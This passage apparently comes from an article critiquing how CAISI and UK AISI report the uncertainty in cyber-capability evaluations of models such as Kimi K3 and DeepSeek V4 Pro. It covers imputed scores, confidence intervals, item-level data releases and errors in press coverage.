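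CAISI provides the most detail on test conditions, including token budgets, agent software and safeguards, and it clearly marks the imputed score in both reports. In the May evaluation, it also gives the weights and says it committed to its suite in advance. But it gives DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall level a margin of ±28 points, the same as GPT-5.5's, although part of one model's CTF results was imputed. Without the subset's size, readers can't tell whether the margin fully reflects the missing attempts. CAISI said in May that it planned to publish a fuller account of the method, which could answer this.

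The Kimi K3 assessment by UK AISI and CAISI makes the most important disclosure for its chart by naming the single benchmark, giving its size and explaining that it made the interval larger. It could also have stated the interval's width and whether the interval allows for untested skills. For a level with the margins calculated earlier, a sufficient note would be: "We ran 41 V8 exploit tasks and no CTF tasks. The 95% margin is ±114 points for similar V8 tasks and about ±132 for the average of exploit and CTF skill."

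Publishing results for each task would let outsiders do much of this work. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for making this standard practice, and points out that such data can show whether a benchmark measures one coherent capability. For sensitive cyber tasks, an evaluator could replace the task names with codes and publish only the area, difficulty level, number of attempts and outcomes. That would be enough to run the hide-and-re-estimate check without revealing how to attack anything. The section on analysing and reporting results in CAISI's draft guide for benchmark evaluations would be a natural place to ask for this data.

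### How the press relayed the Kimi K3 caveat

TechInformed reported in one sentence that Kimi K3 was given only selected tests because of its hosting setup, and that the model's overall estimate had a wider confidence interval because the estimate relied on ExploitBench alone. The sentence used no statistics beyond those the institutes had published.

The Decoder reproduced the capability chart and described both countries' trends, but mentioned neither the selective testing nor the wider interval. It reported the individual test scores accurately and noted that the American models ran without their system-level safeguards. Its chart caption says that 400 points mean a tenfold increase in the probability of solving a task, but the institutes had written that the odds increase tenfold. For a model with a 30% chance of success, tenfold odds would raise that chance to 81%, while a tenfold probability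 would be impossible because it would exceed 100%.

The layout of the assessment may have contributed to the omission. The institutes explain Kimi K3's wider interval in the paragraph above the chart, but the caption only identifies the error bars as 95% confidence intervals, so anyone who copies the chart with its caption leaves out that explanation. CAISI already uses open circles on its charts for models that were not at the frontier. It could also give partly tested models their own symbol and put "one benchmark, 41 tasks" in the caption.
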